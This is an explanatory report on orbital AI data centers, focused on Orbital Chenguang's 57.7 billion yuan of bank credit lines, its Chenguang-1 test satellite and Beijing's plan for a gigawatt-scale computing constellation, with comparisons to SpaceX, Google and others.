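# Orbital Chenguang's $8.4 billion in credit lines and the US–China competition over AI computing in space

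## What is an orbital data center?

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites working together, whose main job is computing, including work that customers on the ground send up. It draws electricity from solar panels, sheds heat into space and returns results by laser or radio. Companies in the United States and China announced a series of these projects in 2025 and 2026, mostly intended for artificial intelligence. AI uses a great deal of electricity, and in the right orbit a solar panel is in sunlight almost all the time.

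Nobody yet runs an orbital data center at commercial scale. Satellites already do some on-board processing, a more modest kind of computing, and news reports often use the same name for both.

### On-board processing and work from the ground

On-board processing is computing on a satellite that handles data gathered in space, so that less has to be sent to Earth. It is needed because a satellite can collect more data than its radio link can carry. *Space AI Infrastructure* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Earth observation satellite that takes 1 to 2 terabytes of pictures a day and can send 220 megabits per second. Sending everything would take 10 to 20 hours a day, but the satellite can reach a ground station only during short passes. An on-board computer can discard useless pictures first, as the European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1 did with images spoiled by cloud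 (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Infrastructure in Space*).

An AI model aboard China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, whose first twelve satellites launched in May 2025, identifies and classifies gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes of high-energy radiation from distant cosmic explosions. For some tasks, this onboard processing cuts the data sent down each day from several hundred megabytes to tens of kilobytes, and the processing time from hours to seconds, according to 反熵 (2026) in *中国正在把一座“数据中心”拆开送上太空*, a commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

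An orbital data center that takes over work from the ground receives data from Earth, such as a question typed to a chatbot, and sends back an answer. This is a harder task than on-board processing because the alternative is a building with a power line, cooling equipment and technicians. On-board processing only has to improve on a slow radio link, and even a small, expensive computer can do that.

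The terms in use do little to distinguish these. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (2026) separates "in-orbit data processing" from "ground-to-space computation offloading", but counts both as functions of a space data center. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) uses the same term for a shared service that processes data in orbit, largely for other satellites. Chinese state media use "space computing" more broadly still. Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026) defines it to include any processing or storage of data on a satellite or space station. A headline announcing a data center in orbit may therefore leave unclear where the data came from.

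A few projects fall between the two. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a test satellite the size of a small fridge (O'Callaghan, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*). It carried an Nvidia H100, a chip built for data centers on the ground. In August 2026 Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications said that its Tiansuan constellation of 16 satellites had begun a regular service to which outside users can submit computing tasks. More than 100 users had tried it by then, though Xinhua still calls it experimental.

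That is a long way from a commercial data center. Li and colleagues, several of whom work at the same Beijing university, classify orbital data centers as "visions or reported plans". SpaceX, which has the largest plans, warned investors that its orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", in a filing quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American securities law requires companies to list such risks, so the warning is partly routine, but it is a fair description of a technology that no one has tried at scale.

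### The parts of a computing satellite

Most designs share the same main parts, and two serve as examples here. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google's research project, Suncatcher. SpaceX has published figures for AI1, the first satellite design for Starmind, its planned constellation of up to one million computing satellites.

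The solar array turns sunlight into electricity and is the spacecraft's most prominent part. According to SpaceX's *Starmind* page, AI1 would measure 70 meters from wingtip to wingtip and supply its computers with an average of 120 kilowatts.

The chips that do the computing are much the same as those in data centers on Earth, either graphics processing units (GPUs) or, in Google's case, its own tensor processing units (TPUs). Radiation in orbit slowly wears them out and can also flip a single bit, turning a 0 into a 1 in the middle of a calculation. No technician can replace a chip that fails, so an operator has to launch spare capacity or accept that the satellite loses computing power as it ages.

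Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. On the ground, fans and water carry that heat away. In orbit, there is no surrounding air or water to absorb it, so pipes carry it from the chips to a radiator, a panel that emits heat as infrared light. Radiation is the only way to remove heat permanently in space, and the size and weight of the radiators are among the main points of dispute over cost.

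Laser links connect the satellites. Commercial links carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers. In Google's clusters on the ground, each chip exchanges hundreds of gigabits per second with others, so existing links are far too slow for many satellites to work as one machine. Google proposes flying the satellites very close together, because a laser beam spreads as it travels and a nearby receiver catches more of its light. Google's paper describes a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. In a laboratory test, the team sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap.

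The last part is the link to the ground, which can use radio or lasers. Lasers can carry more data, but clouds disrupt them more than radio. SpaceX plans for AI1 to send its results by laser to the company's existing Starlink internet satellites, which would relay them to the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider radio good enough for a pilot project.

### Low Earth orbit and the dawn-dusk orbit

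Nearly all these plans use low Earth orbit, the region between about 200 and 2,000 kilometers up. Its great advantage is that it is close. Wang and colleagues calculate that a radio signal takes about 4 milliseconds to travel to a satellite overhead at 600 kilometers and back, compared with 240 milliseconds for geostationary orbit, at 35,786 kilometers, where many television satellites sit.

The drawback is that satellites in most low orbits pass through the Earth's shadow every time they circle the planet, which takes roughly an hour and a half to two hours. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a report from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, describes a cost model that assumes sunlight on 60% of the path. For the rest of the orbit, the satellite must run on batteries, which are heavy, or leave its chips idle.

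The dawn-dusk orbit avoids this almost completely. A satellite in this orbit flies along the line between the day and night sides of the Earth, passing near both poles, and the Sun shines on it from the side the whole way round. On the ground below, it is always about sunrise or sunset.

But the Earth moves around the Sun. If the plane of the orbit stayed fixed in space, it would lie edge-on to the Sun after three months, and the satellite would pass through shadow on every lap. The Earth's bulge at the equator can prevent this, because its pull slowly turns the plane of the orbit. With the right combination of altitude and tilt, the plane turns about one degree a day, or 360 degrees a year, and so keeps pace with the Sun. Such an orbit is called sun-synchronous, and the dawn-dusk orbit is the one that follows the line between day and night. Wang and colleagues put its usual altitude for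 this purpose at 700 to 1,200 kilometers, while Google's example cluster flies at 650.

Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits get almost constant sunlight. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, those in lower orbits pass briefly through the Earth's shadow on each lap during part of the year. This happens less in higher orbits.

A solar panel in orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy per year as one at middle latitudes on the ground, according to Google's paper. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an assessment by a research group that studies the consequences of AI, puts the figure at three to five times. Much of the difference arises because Forethought compares orbit with a good solar site, where a panel on the ground already produces more.

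Satellites in this orbit pass over most places only around sunrise and sunset, so a user at midday has to reach them through other satellites, which slows the response slightly.

### Training and inference

AI computing comes in two main kinds. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a huge set of examples. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request.

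Forethought and the consultancy Bain both expect inference to move to orbit before training because it depends less on fast links between machines. Chatbot requests are independent of one another, so a satellite can answer one without exchanging data with other satellites. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange corrections at every step. None can continue until the exchange is done, so slow links delay the whole group.

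Radiation may also be a bigger problem for training than for inference. When Google's researchers fired protons at one of the company's TPUs, the results implied about one undetected error in every 3 million inferences at the dose expected in orbit. They judged this rate probably acceptable for inference but left the question open for training, where an error can end up in the model itself.

NSDPI, by contrast, expects training to go first, because training jobs run in batches and nobody is waiting for an instant reply. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* likewise considers work sent up from the ground best suited to training. Training does tolerate delay between satellite and user better than inference does, but from low orbit that delay is only a few milliseconds, which few users would notice. The traffic between chips matters more, and training is much more demanding than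 inference in that respect. Starting with training makes sense for jobs small enough to fit on one satellite, or perhaps for tight formations like Google's if they work.

Inference is also limited when a model is too big for a single satellite. Wang and colleagues consider satellites that share one model and are spaced evenly around an orbit at 800 kilometers, about 4,900 kilometers apart. Each token, the fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step, then requires at least one hop between satellites. That adds at least 16.4 milliseconds per token and limits any one answer to at most about 60 tokens a second. This is fast enough for a person reading along, but it would noticeably delay a program waiting for thousands of tokens.

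### Watts and TOPS

The industry measures data centers by the electric power they draw. A kilowatt is 1,000 watts, roughly what a small electric heater or a single top-end AI chip uses. A rack, the cabinet that holds servers, draws around 100 kilowatts when it is full of AI chips, so one AI1 satellite, with its 120 kilowatts, would do roughly the work of one rack. The largest AI campuses on the ground are planned in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and matching a one-gigawatt campus would take more than 8,000 AI1 satellites. O'Callaghan cites a figure of 415 terawatt-hours for the electricity the world's data centers used in 2024, which is an average draw of about 47 gigawatts.

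Chinese projects more often quote computing speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. (A thousand TOPS make one POPS.) An operation here is a single addition or multiplication, which takes less work when the numbers are shorter. In the INT8 format, each number takes up eight bits and can have 256 different values, while in INT4 it takes up four bits and can have only 16. A chip built for both can typically do about twice as many operations per second in INT4, and its maker can truthfully advertise either figure, so a TOPS figure is hard to interpret without its format. Training generally needs longer numbers, which lowers the count further.

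反熵 lists a top computing speed of 744 TOPS per satellite for the Three-Body constellation but does not name the number format, so readers cannot compare the figure with the rating of Starcloud's Nvidia chip. The first twelve satellites total 5 POPS, an average of about 420 TOPS each, well below that maximum.

Even a properly labeled figure gives only a satellite's maximum computing capacity. Li and colleagues studied measurements from a working satellite, BUPT-1, and found that heat and available energy limited how much of its capacity it could use from moment to moment.

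### Who is competing, and over what

The Chinese company with the most potential funding is Orbital Chenguang, a Beijing startup that announced credit lines of 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) from twelve banks in April 2026. Among American companies, SpaceX's plans are the furthest along. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite systems, authorized SpaceX in November 2026 to launch up to one million Starmind satellites. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has asked the FCC for more than 50,000, according to the technology site Built In, and Google and Starcloud also have plans. The companies are competing for AI work that now runs on the ground. NSDPI also sees a contest over radio frequencies and places in orbit, which latecomers may find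 hard to get, and over military uses of computing in space.

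## What did Orbital Chenguang secure in April 2026?

On 20 April 2026 Orbital Chenguang announced that it had sold shares to eight investors for an undisclosed sum and arranged credit lines of 57.7 billion yuan with twelve Chinese banks. The $8.4 billion in the headlines is the most the banks might later lend under those credit lines, and does not include the cash raised from the share sale.

### The share sale

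The company called the sale its Pre-A1 round, meaning that it came before a startup's first large funding round, the Series A. China in Space's *China Seriously Backs Space-Based Compute With Over 57 Billion Yuan Financed*, which gives the fullest account of the announcement in English, lists these investors:

- Haisong Capital
- Cathay Capital
- Inno Angel Fund
- Anhui Xinhua Group
- Zhike Industrial Investment
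- Kunlun Capital
- Lizhe Fund
- 中信建投投资, which China in Space translates as CITIC Securities Investment, though it is the investment arm of a different brokerage, CSC Financial

Nobody has published the price, but filings by a listed shareholder, the packaging-paper maker Shanghai Shunhao New Materials (Shunhao), give some idea of the scale. In March, Shunhao's shareholders agreed not to take part in Orbital Chenguang's new share issue. According to a Shunhao filing from early April, its stake would therefore fall from 27.8174% to 23.7756%. Shunhao's own holding stayed the same, so the fall reflects only the growth in Orbital Chenguang's total share capital. The new stake is 85.5% of the old one, which means that buyers of the new shares received about 14.5% of the enlarged company.

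The timing suggests that this was the Pre-A1 round. If so, the company would be valued at about 6.9 times the amount raised. Even a round of 1 billion yuan, very large for a startup at this stage, would value it at about 6.9 billion yuan, less than an eighth of the credit lines.

The individual sums on record are much smaller. A partnership linked to Shunhao planned to put 25 million yuan into the same share issue. In January, Shunhao's board had approved an investment of 74.98 million yuan, with one director, Zhang Shancong, abstaining because of a conflict of interest. Zhang is chairman and chief scientist of Orbital Chenguang and head of the Astro-future Institute, the city-backed body that incubated it. Shunhao may not have paid exactly that amount, since its later *Progress announcement on capital increase and related transactions* shows that another shareholder was brought in before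 the contract was signed. The credit lines are about 770 times as large as the investment the board approved.

### The twelve banks

Semafor's *China bets on data centers in space* (2026) describes the lenders as "state-owned or -linked". That description is right for eleven of them but debatable for China Minsheng Bank, which private companies founded in the 1990s.

| Bank | Main owners | Type |
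|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | Central government, through its holding company Central Huijin | Central state |
| Agricultural Bank of China | Central Huijin and the Ministry of Finance | Central state |
| Bank of Communications | Ministry of Finance, with HSBC as a large minority holder | Central state |
| China CITIC Bank | CITIC Group, a central state conglomerate | Central state |
| China Everbright Bank | China Everbright Group, a central state conglomerate | Central state |
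| China Merchants Bank | China Merchants Group, a central state company, is the largest holder but lacks a majority | Central state, in part |
| Shanghai Pudong Development Bank | Shanghai city companies | Local state |
| Industrial Bank | Fujian province is the largest holder | Local state |
| Huaxia Bank | Shougang, a steel group that belongs to Beijing, and other state companies | Local and central state |
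| Bank of Beijing | Beijing city companies, with the Dutch bank ING as a large holder | Local state and foreign |
| Bank of Hangzhou | Hangzhou city companies | Local state |
| China Minsheng Bank | Mostly private companies, though its largest holder is an insurer that the state rescued | Mainly private |

State ownership gives officials a say in which industries these banks favor. But all twelve are also listed companies with credit committees, and their managers are accountable for bad loans.

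Orbital Chenguang's 57.7 billion yuan total is so large mainly because it combines credit from twelve banks. The published accounts don't break it down by bank, but the average is 4.8 billion yuan each, which is not unusual for an announcement of this kind. In September 2026, the business news service Yicai reported that Agricultural Bank of China and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) had each signed a strategic credit agreement for 5 billion yuan with a satellite company, to support another planned computing constellation. The headline of a Securities Times (证券时报) report that month, *授信80亿元！农行广州分行与杰创智能达成战略合作*, announced 8 billion yuan of credit for a technology company from a single city branch of Agricultural Bank.

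### How a strategic credit line works

The Chinese term for these arrangements is *zhanlüe shouxin* (战略授信), or strategic credit. *Shouxin* covers guarantees and other forms of bank credit as well as loans. Details vary from bank to bank, but the usual path from announcement to repayment runs like this:

1. The bank and the company sign a framework agreement that names a ceiling and the kinds of business they hope to do together. Some banks issue only a letter of intent, which states a willingness to lend and promises less.
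2. The bank's credit staff examine the company's accounts, owners and existing debts, and set a working limit. They review it regularly, and it can be lower than the ceiling in the agreement.
3. When the company needs money, it applies for a particular loan for a stated purpose. For a satellite factory or a batch of satellites, the bank would want to see permits, a budget and some evidence of future income. It can still refuse.
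4. The company offers security. This may be land, buildings, equipment, payments due from customers, or a guarantee from a stronger company.
5. The bank pays out the loan, often in stages and often straight to the suppliers. This is the drawdown, and the company owes interest only from this point and only on the amount drawn.
6. The company repays the loan with interest, normally out of the income from whatever it built.

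An orbital data center is hard to finance this way. A bank could in principle take over the rights to a satellite, but it would be harder to sell than a factory because few buyers would want a used computer that nobody can repair. Future income is also hard to show, because Orbital Chenguang has reported no revenue from orbit. The banks would probably look for a guarantor or lend against property on the ground, but the published accounts of the April deal mention no guarantor or collateral.

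The company would also need far more equity. Chinese rules require investors in a fixed-asset project, such as a factory, to put up a minimum share of its cost themselves, which is 20% for most industries. If regulators treated a constellation as an ordinary industrial project, Orbital Chenguang would need at least 14.4 billion yuan from investors to borrow the full 57.7 billion for it, far more than it is known to have received.

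There is no public record of how much companies in this industry have drawn from such credit lines. The September agreements come closest to one, because they state a first installment of 500 million yuan from each of the two banks, together a tenth of the 10 billion yuan total. Yicai's report gives no schedule for the rest and does not show that the companies have drawn any of the first installment. The accounts of Orbital Chenguang's lines mention no first installment.

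A large credit line does not guarantee that a company will have enough cash. In November 2022, during China's property crisis, big state banks announced more than a trillion yuan of credit for property developers. Country Garden was one of the developers they named and had a public agreement with several state banks, but it defaulted on its foreign bonds less than a year later. Its troubles were far worse than any known at Orbital Chenguang.

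### "Financing commitments" or potential loans?

English-language reports described the same deal in different terms. China in Space's headline described the 57 billion yuan as "financed", though its text referred to strategic credit lines. Semafor wrote of $8.4 billion in "financing commitments". *China backs orbital data center startup with $8.4 billion in credit lines* (Jones, 2026), in the trade publication SpaceNews, cautioned that agreements of this type typically represent potential financing, not committed capital.

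The Chinese reports support Jones and suggest that "credit lines" overstates how firm part of the money is. *太空算力真火，创企3个月融资已3轮*, a June 2026 report in the Shanghai Securities News, states that the company had signed strategic credit agreements with banks or obtained letters of intent from them, for 57.7 billion yuan in all. ChinaVenture, a Chinese investment news service, used nearly the same words that month. Neither report gives separate figures for the agreements and the letters, so some of the total may rest on letters from banks that had not yet agreed to a framework or a loan.

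Semafor's wording is weak evidence for the other reading. Its item is a few sentences long and cites SpaceNews, so it looks like a loose paraphrase rather than independent reporting on the contracts.

In corporate lending, a "commitment" generally obliges the bank to lend when the borrower asks, provided the borrower meets the contract's conditions. The bank usually charges a fee on the unused credit because it has to keep capital ready. No account of the April deal describes such an obligation or fee.

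On the evidence so far, the $8.4 billion (57.7 billion yuan) is the most the banks have said they may lend, not an amount they have promised. There is still reason to expect some lending. The legal form arguably matters less in China, where the banks mostly answer to governments. Beijing's city government supports the project, and a bank that has publicly put its name to it may be reluctant to turn the company away. That could well make approval easier, especially for a modest first loan.

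### What the loans would cost

Suppose the company borrowed at 3% a year, China's benchmark one-year lending rate after a cut in May 2025. A startup with little collateral would probably pay more.

Orbital Chenguang would pay about 173 million yuan ($25 million) a year in interest if it drew a tenth of its credit lines, or 5.77 billion yuan, and about 1.73 billion yuan ($250 million) if it drew all of them. Each additional percentage point of interest would add 58 million yuan a year in the first case and 577 million in the second.

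Repaying the smaller loan's principal evenly over ten years would take another 577 million yuan a year. Banks often let borrowers defer principal payments during construction, but they normally still collect interest.

China in Space puts the Astro-future Institute's earlier backing, from the computer maker Lenovo and the Beijing city government, at 140 million yuan or more. One year's interest on a tenth of the credit lines would be of the same order of magnitude. Without revenue, Orbital Chenguang would have to pay that interest from its investors' money.

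The company has good reason to borrow little for now. The Shanghai Securities News describes it as still in engineering validation, meaning it is testing whether its designs work. Equity suits that stage better than debt because the company does not have to repay shareholders if a test fails. Debt makes more sense once a company can build the same satellite many times and has customers for it.

### Money raised since April

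Orbital Chenguang has kept selling shares. In May it raised money from four funds: Beijing's artificial intelligence fund, the city's fund for commercial spaceflight and low-altitude aviation, a venture fund of the Capital Science and Technology Development Group, and a Zhongguancun Science City fund that helps turn research into products. In June it announced another round, whose investors included Baidu's venture arm, Gongrong Shunxi, Jianxin Beijing, Guoke Investment, Addor Capital, Huaqiang Capital and Feitu Ventures. ChinaVenture said this pace was rare for a company still testing its technology.

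Two of the June investors have names that large state banks use for their investment businesses: Gongrong (ICBC) and Jianxin (China Construction Bank). Neither bank is among the twelve that offered credit. Bank groups have also invested in other Chinese space companies. The Securities Times reported in August that bank-owned investment companies were the main investors in a new round at the rocket maker i-Space, which had just received a first installment of nearly 1 billion yuan. Equity is firmer support than a credit line because the bank's group has already put in money and shares the loss if the company fails.

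The company has not published a valuation or the size of any of its three rounds in 2026. Its registered capital rose in June from about 9.54 million to 10.02 million yuan as Baidu's fund, Gongrong Shunxi and others became shareholders, according to company records cited by the financial site JRJ. The new shares made up about 4.8% of the enlarged company. The increase doesn't show how much the company raised, because registered capital counts only the nominal value of shares, and investors in a startup usually pay many times that.

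Shunhao's share price is an unreliable guide to what Orbital Chenguang might be worth. The shares trade at about 167 times annual earnings, compared with 21 times for the Chinese paper industry, and in late November they beat the market by more than 20% in three trading days. Shunhao linked the jump to general enthusiasm for computing and space stocks and to the American approval of SpaceX's constellation. In a filing dated 1 December 2026, it warned investors that Orbital Chenguang was a startup with no profits yet and that commercial use could take a long time.

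As of early December 2026, no loan under the April credit lines had been disclosed. At Shunhao's investor briefing in September, a shareholder estimated that commercial use was five to ten years away and asked about the risks. Management replied that it remained confident, and reported no new financing. The December filing does not mention a loan either, and Shunhao's board stated there that it knew of no undisclosed matter likely to have a large effect on the company's share price. This is only weak evidence that Orbital Chenguang has borrowed nothing. Shunhao is a minority shareholder and does not include Orbital Chenguang in its consolidated accounts, so a modest first loan could easily have gone unreported.

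## What does Orbital Chenguang plan to build, and what has it flown?

In November 2025 the Beijing city government and a local research institute announced a plan for a data center of more than one gigawatt in a dawn-dusk orbit by 2035. Orbital Chenguang raised its money to start work on that plan. Its only satellite so far, Chenguang-1, launched in July 2026 and has a peak power of 6 kilowatts.

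### The institute, the company and the city

The Beijing Astro-future Institute of Space Technology drew up the plan and incubated the company, and Zhang Shancong heads both the institute and the company. English-language reports translate the company's name differently. For example, *Institute to build space data centers* (Yang and Wang, 2025) calls it Beijing Orbit Twilight Technology.

The institute's main public backers are the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and the Administrative Commission of Zhongguancun Science Park, which oversees the city's main technology district. *Beijing Institute to Build China's First Space Computing Center* (Tang, 2025) reports that Gong Weimi, a deputy director of the Zhongguancun commission, promised more support from the city. A year later Guo Lantao, a deputy director of both commissions, said Beijing had made the space data center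 a priority in its innovation plans for 2026–2030 (*北京太空数据中心建设取得重大阶段性进展*, Beijing News, 2026). The institute's known funding is modest by comparison, at 140 million yuan or more.

The institute and the company are hard to tell apart. The Beijing Daily's *京研“算力上天”技术启动验证* (2026) credits the institute with the overall design of Chenguang-1, while Yicai's *京沪抢抓太空算力未来产业* (2026) credits Orbital Chenguang. The company has the credit lines, but the institute announced the satellite's results and offers its services to users, so a lender would want to know which of them owns the satellite and would receive any income from it.

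The institute also leads a consortium that grew from 24 members in November 2025 to 54 a year later. They include satellite makers, launch companies, ground station operators and users of satellite data. Some members supplied parts of Chenguang-1: Jiguang Xingtong made the laser terminal, Yidong Yuhang the electric thrusters and Guoke Huanyu the main electronics unit. The membership figure is a poor measure of progress because the November announcements do not specify what the 30 newcomers will contribute.

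Other support comes from a city research laboratory for space computing, which Beijing approved in July 2026. The laboratory has begun offering consortium members grants for work on power, cooling and related problems. Orbital Chenguang has also agreed with the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus to study energy management for larger orbital data centers.

### Three phases to 2035

Xinhua's *Beijing to build space data center 700-800 km above Earth* (2025) describes a centralized system with computing in orbit, data relays, and control from the ground. The Shanghai Securities News' *太空算力“星”途* (2026) calls the constellation the "926 Project".

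| Period | Main tasks | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2027 | Solve the main power and cooling problems; build a series of test satellites | A first computing constellation |
| 2028–2030 | Develop assembly in orbit; bring costs close to those of data centers on the ground | A second constellation |
| 2031–2035 | Mass-produce satellites, launch them and join them together | A large data center that can train and run advanced AI models |

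Most accounts agree on this outline. The detail that assembly will be developed in the second phase comes from *Data Center Construction Shifts To Space* in GMT8 Press, a minor news site.

The first phase has a limited goal, which Yicai gives as *tianshu tiansuan* (天数天算), or computing in space on data gathered in space. Satellites would process their own data or data from other satellites, which does not require the company to compete with data centers on the ground.

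Tang reports a computing goal of 1,000 petaflops within three years and 400,000 by 2030. A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point calculations per second, the kind that AI training uses. According to the Beijing Daily, all of Beijing had 82,000 petaflops of AI computing on the ground in mid-2026, so the 2030 target is almost five times that.

Chenguang-1 is rated at 25,000 TOPS in the INT4 format, which is roughly 6 petaflops in a 16-bit format if its chips slow down in the usual proportion with longer numbers. At that speed, the first target would require about 160 such satellites. The second would require about 64,000, with a combined peak power of some 380 megawatts. Better chips would reduce these numbers, perhaps by a lot. The 2030 target is also hard to reconcile with the plan's own schedule, in which mass production starts only in 2031.

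### Sixteen data centers or thousands of satellites?

Accounts of the plan differ widely on the number of spacecraft. Yang and Wang report that the institute intends to build 16 centralized data centers, with an estimated 16 gigawatts across the network. China in Space also describes a constellation of 16 spacecraft. Jones, in SpaceNews, inferred that the project would need thousands of satellites.

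Sixteen is probably the number of finished data centers, and the thousands are probably modules that rockets would launch separately. According to Tang, Chenguang-1 is the model for a standard module, and a large data center would grow as more modules docked with it. A one-gigawatt data center would need a thousand modules even if each supplied a full megawatt, which is more than 160 times the peak power of Chenguang-1.

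The power figures are harder to reconcile. The city's announcement put the system's power at more than one gigawatt, rather than 16. But it also said that each sub-center could hold millions of cards, the circuit boards that carry AI chips. Chenguang-1 has eight cards and 6 kilowatts of power, so at that ratio a million cards would need 750 megawatts. A sub-center with several million would use more than a gigawatt by itself, which fits the 16-gigawatt figure better.

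One gigawatt is still the better figure to use, because it is the minimum that city officials have publicly set. Sixteen gigawatts would be about a third of the average power that the world's data centers drew in 2024.

### Assembly in orbit

Docking would let the Beijing project's modules exchange data by cable, which can carry far more than today's laser links between satellites and would therefore suit AI training. Google hopes to solve the same bandwidth problem by flying satellites close together.

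The published plan does not describe the procedure, but the construction of space stations gives a good idea of it:

1. A rocket puts a module into an orbit slightly below the data center. A lower orbit takes less time, so the module gradually catches up.
2. The module raises its orbit with its thrusters and makes its final approach, guided by cameras and laser rangefinders.
3. A docking port or a robotic arm catches the module, and latches lock it in place.
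4. Connectors join the power and data lines. Pipes for coolant might need joining too, unless each module keeps its own radiator.
5. The control software adjusts to the new weight and shape, so that the larger structure can still keep its solar panels facing the Sun.

China has experience with most of these steps. In 2022 two laboratory modules docked automatically with its space station, and a robotic arm later moved each to its permanent port. But the station has only three main modules, and astronauts on board could help if something went wrong. A gigawatt data center might have a thousand modules or more and no crew. Each joint would add a possible point of failure, and a structure with square kilometers of panels would bend and shake whenever a new module docked.

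Separate satellites avoid these problems, but their links are slower. Docking therefore makes the most sense if the institute really wants to train large models in orbit. For inference on models that fit on one satellite, docking would add a lot of difficulty for little gain. Chenguang-1 does not settle the matter, since its published aims do not include docking.

### Chenguang-1 reaches orbit

Xinhua reported in November 2025 that engineers had finished developing the first test satellite, and that it would launch by the end of the year or in early 2026. It launched on 24 July 2026, roughly half a year late. The launch reports give no reason for the delay.

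The rocket, a Lijian-1 (also called Kinetica-1) from the Chinese launch company CAS Space, also carried four other satellites. According to *力箭一号遥十五“一箭5星”，搭载智算载荷的卫星入轨* (宋, 2026), Chenguang-1's main task is to test new ways of supplying power and removing heat. It carries a commercial computing server for these tests and a small camera for photographing the Earth. The satellite weighs about 400 kilograms and flies in a dawn-dusk orbit more than 700 kilometers up.

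The server holds eight cards with a combined rating of 25,000 TOPS, or about 3,100 each. The Beijing News printed the total without a number format, but the Beijing Youth Daily's *北京面向全国开放卫星在轨算力* (2026) identifies it as INT4. The total is high for a satellite. Even after conversion to a 16-bit format, it exceeds the combined 5 POPS (5,000 TOPS) of the first twelve Three-Body satellites, whichever format that figure uses.

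The rating describes the hardware on board, and no one has reported the speed it reaches in orbit. Eight top-end AI chips would draw about 8 kilowatts on the ground, which is more than the whole satellite's peak power, so the satellite's cards either use less power or cannot all run at full speed at once.

Cheng Bin, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, told the Beijing Daily that such a server could run common AI models well enough for conversation and text processing. Cheng described it as a basic unit of a data center, far smaller than the clusters of thousands of cards on the ground. Before the launch, Zhang told reporters that "we need to take this small step first".

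**Power.** Chenguang-1's solar array is a concentrator, which focuses sunlight onto a small area of cells. This design needs fewer expensive cells, but the array has to point at the Sun more accurately. Concentrators can also lose power early, as happened on some Boeing communications satellites launched around 2000 after their reflectors clouded over. A few months of good results from Chenguang-1 would therefore not prove that its array can last for years.

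The main power line, or bus, runs at 270 volts, which Zhang says is the highest of any spacecraft now in orbit. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. At 6 kilowatts, the bus carries about 22 amps, compared with 60 amps at 100 volts, a common choice for large satellites. Heat loss in a cable depends on the square of the current, so it falls to about a seventh. The designers can use some of that saving to make the cables thinner and lighter. But high voltages make sparks more likely in the thin, electrically charged gas of low Earth orbit, so a successful test at 270 volts is useful for any larger version.

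**Cooling.** The radiator is a large, flexible sheet made with graphene, a form of carbon that conducts heat very well. Zhang gave its capacity as 500 watts per square meter, which is plausible because a flat panel radiates about that much from one side at a little over 40°C. At that rate, 12 square meters could shed 6 kilowatts. Zhang did not give the temperatures or heat flows that the satellite has recorded in orbit.

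### Who has confirmed the results?

The launch and orbit are easy to confirm because CAS Space reported them and foreign networks track satellites independently. The technical figures come from the institute. At a conference in Beijing on 27 November 2026, Zhang presented the satellite's weight, power, computing speed, voltage and radiator capacity, and said it had passed tests of its main systems and was running stably.

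These claims appeared in the Beijing Youth Daily, the Shanghai Securities News' *算力上天再进一步！* (2026) and the People's Daily's *北京发布太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台* (2026). The repetition adds little support because the reports cover the same event, partly in identical wording.

None of the figures is implausible, and the institute wants more money from the city, so it has reason to avoid claims that its own partners could disprove. But the most useful numbers are missing, including how long the satellite can hold its 6-kilowatt peak, how hot the chips get under a steady load, how often radiation causes errors and how quickly the models produce answers.

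### What the satellite has run

According to the institute, Chenguang-1 has run four specialist AI models and two general ones for users including the China Mobile Research Institute, the software company Zhongke Tianta and the satellite maker Changsha Tianyi. The work covered inference, training and communication between the satellite and the ground.

One of the specialist models is a small version of Huashan, Zhongke Tianta's model for monitoring a satellite's health. According to 李 (2026), in *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空*, its task is to look for faults on Chenguang-1, predict new ones and report on the satellite's condition. It is also supposed to keep learning in orbit from the satellite's data. If this is typical of the "training" in the announcement, that training means adjusting a small model on one server, which is very different from training a leading language model.

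Health monitoring is also a form of on-board processing. Zhongke Tianta belongs to the consortium, so its use of the satellite is not yet evidence of demand from independent customers.

The institute opened Chenguang-1 to outside users on 27 November as a test platform. Universities, research institutes and companies can train or run models on it, and can use its power supply, cooling and ground control to test equipment already on board. The Beijing News describes this as a research service, and the announcement gives no prices.

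The figure of more than 100 users in reports of the event came from Cai Yongxiang, an official at the science commission, who gave it as the total for Chenguang-1 and a second Beijing test platform. The two had run ten models between them. The second platform is probably the Tiansuan cloud, which alone had more than 100 users in August, according to Xinhua, so Chenguang-1 may account for only a few of the total.

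At the same conference, the institute released SUICE V0.1, a language model that interprets satellite images. A user can ask it in ordinary language to count objects in a picture or find what has changed. Zhang said it had outperformed similar methods on several tests. It is an add-on to other language models and does not need a computer in orbit, so it could earn money well before an orbital data center does.

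### From 6 kilowatts to one gigawatt

One gigawatt is about 167,000 times Chenguang-1's peak power. To reach that by the end of 2035, the project would have to double its power in orbit every six to seven months for more than nine years.

At the satellite's ratio of power to weight, a one-gigawatt data center would weigh about 67,000 tonnes, or roughly 160 times as much as the International Space Station. Its radiators would cover 2 square kilometers at the capacity Zhang gives. Larger modules should weigh less per unit of power, because some equipment, such as navigation and control electronics, does not have to grow in proportion to power. A tenfold improvement would still leave 6,700 tonnes to launch and assemble.

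### What the institute promises for 2027

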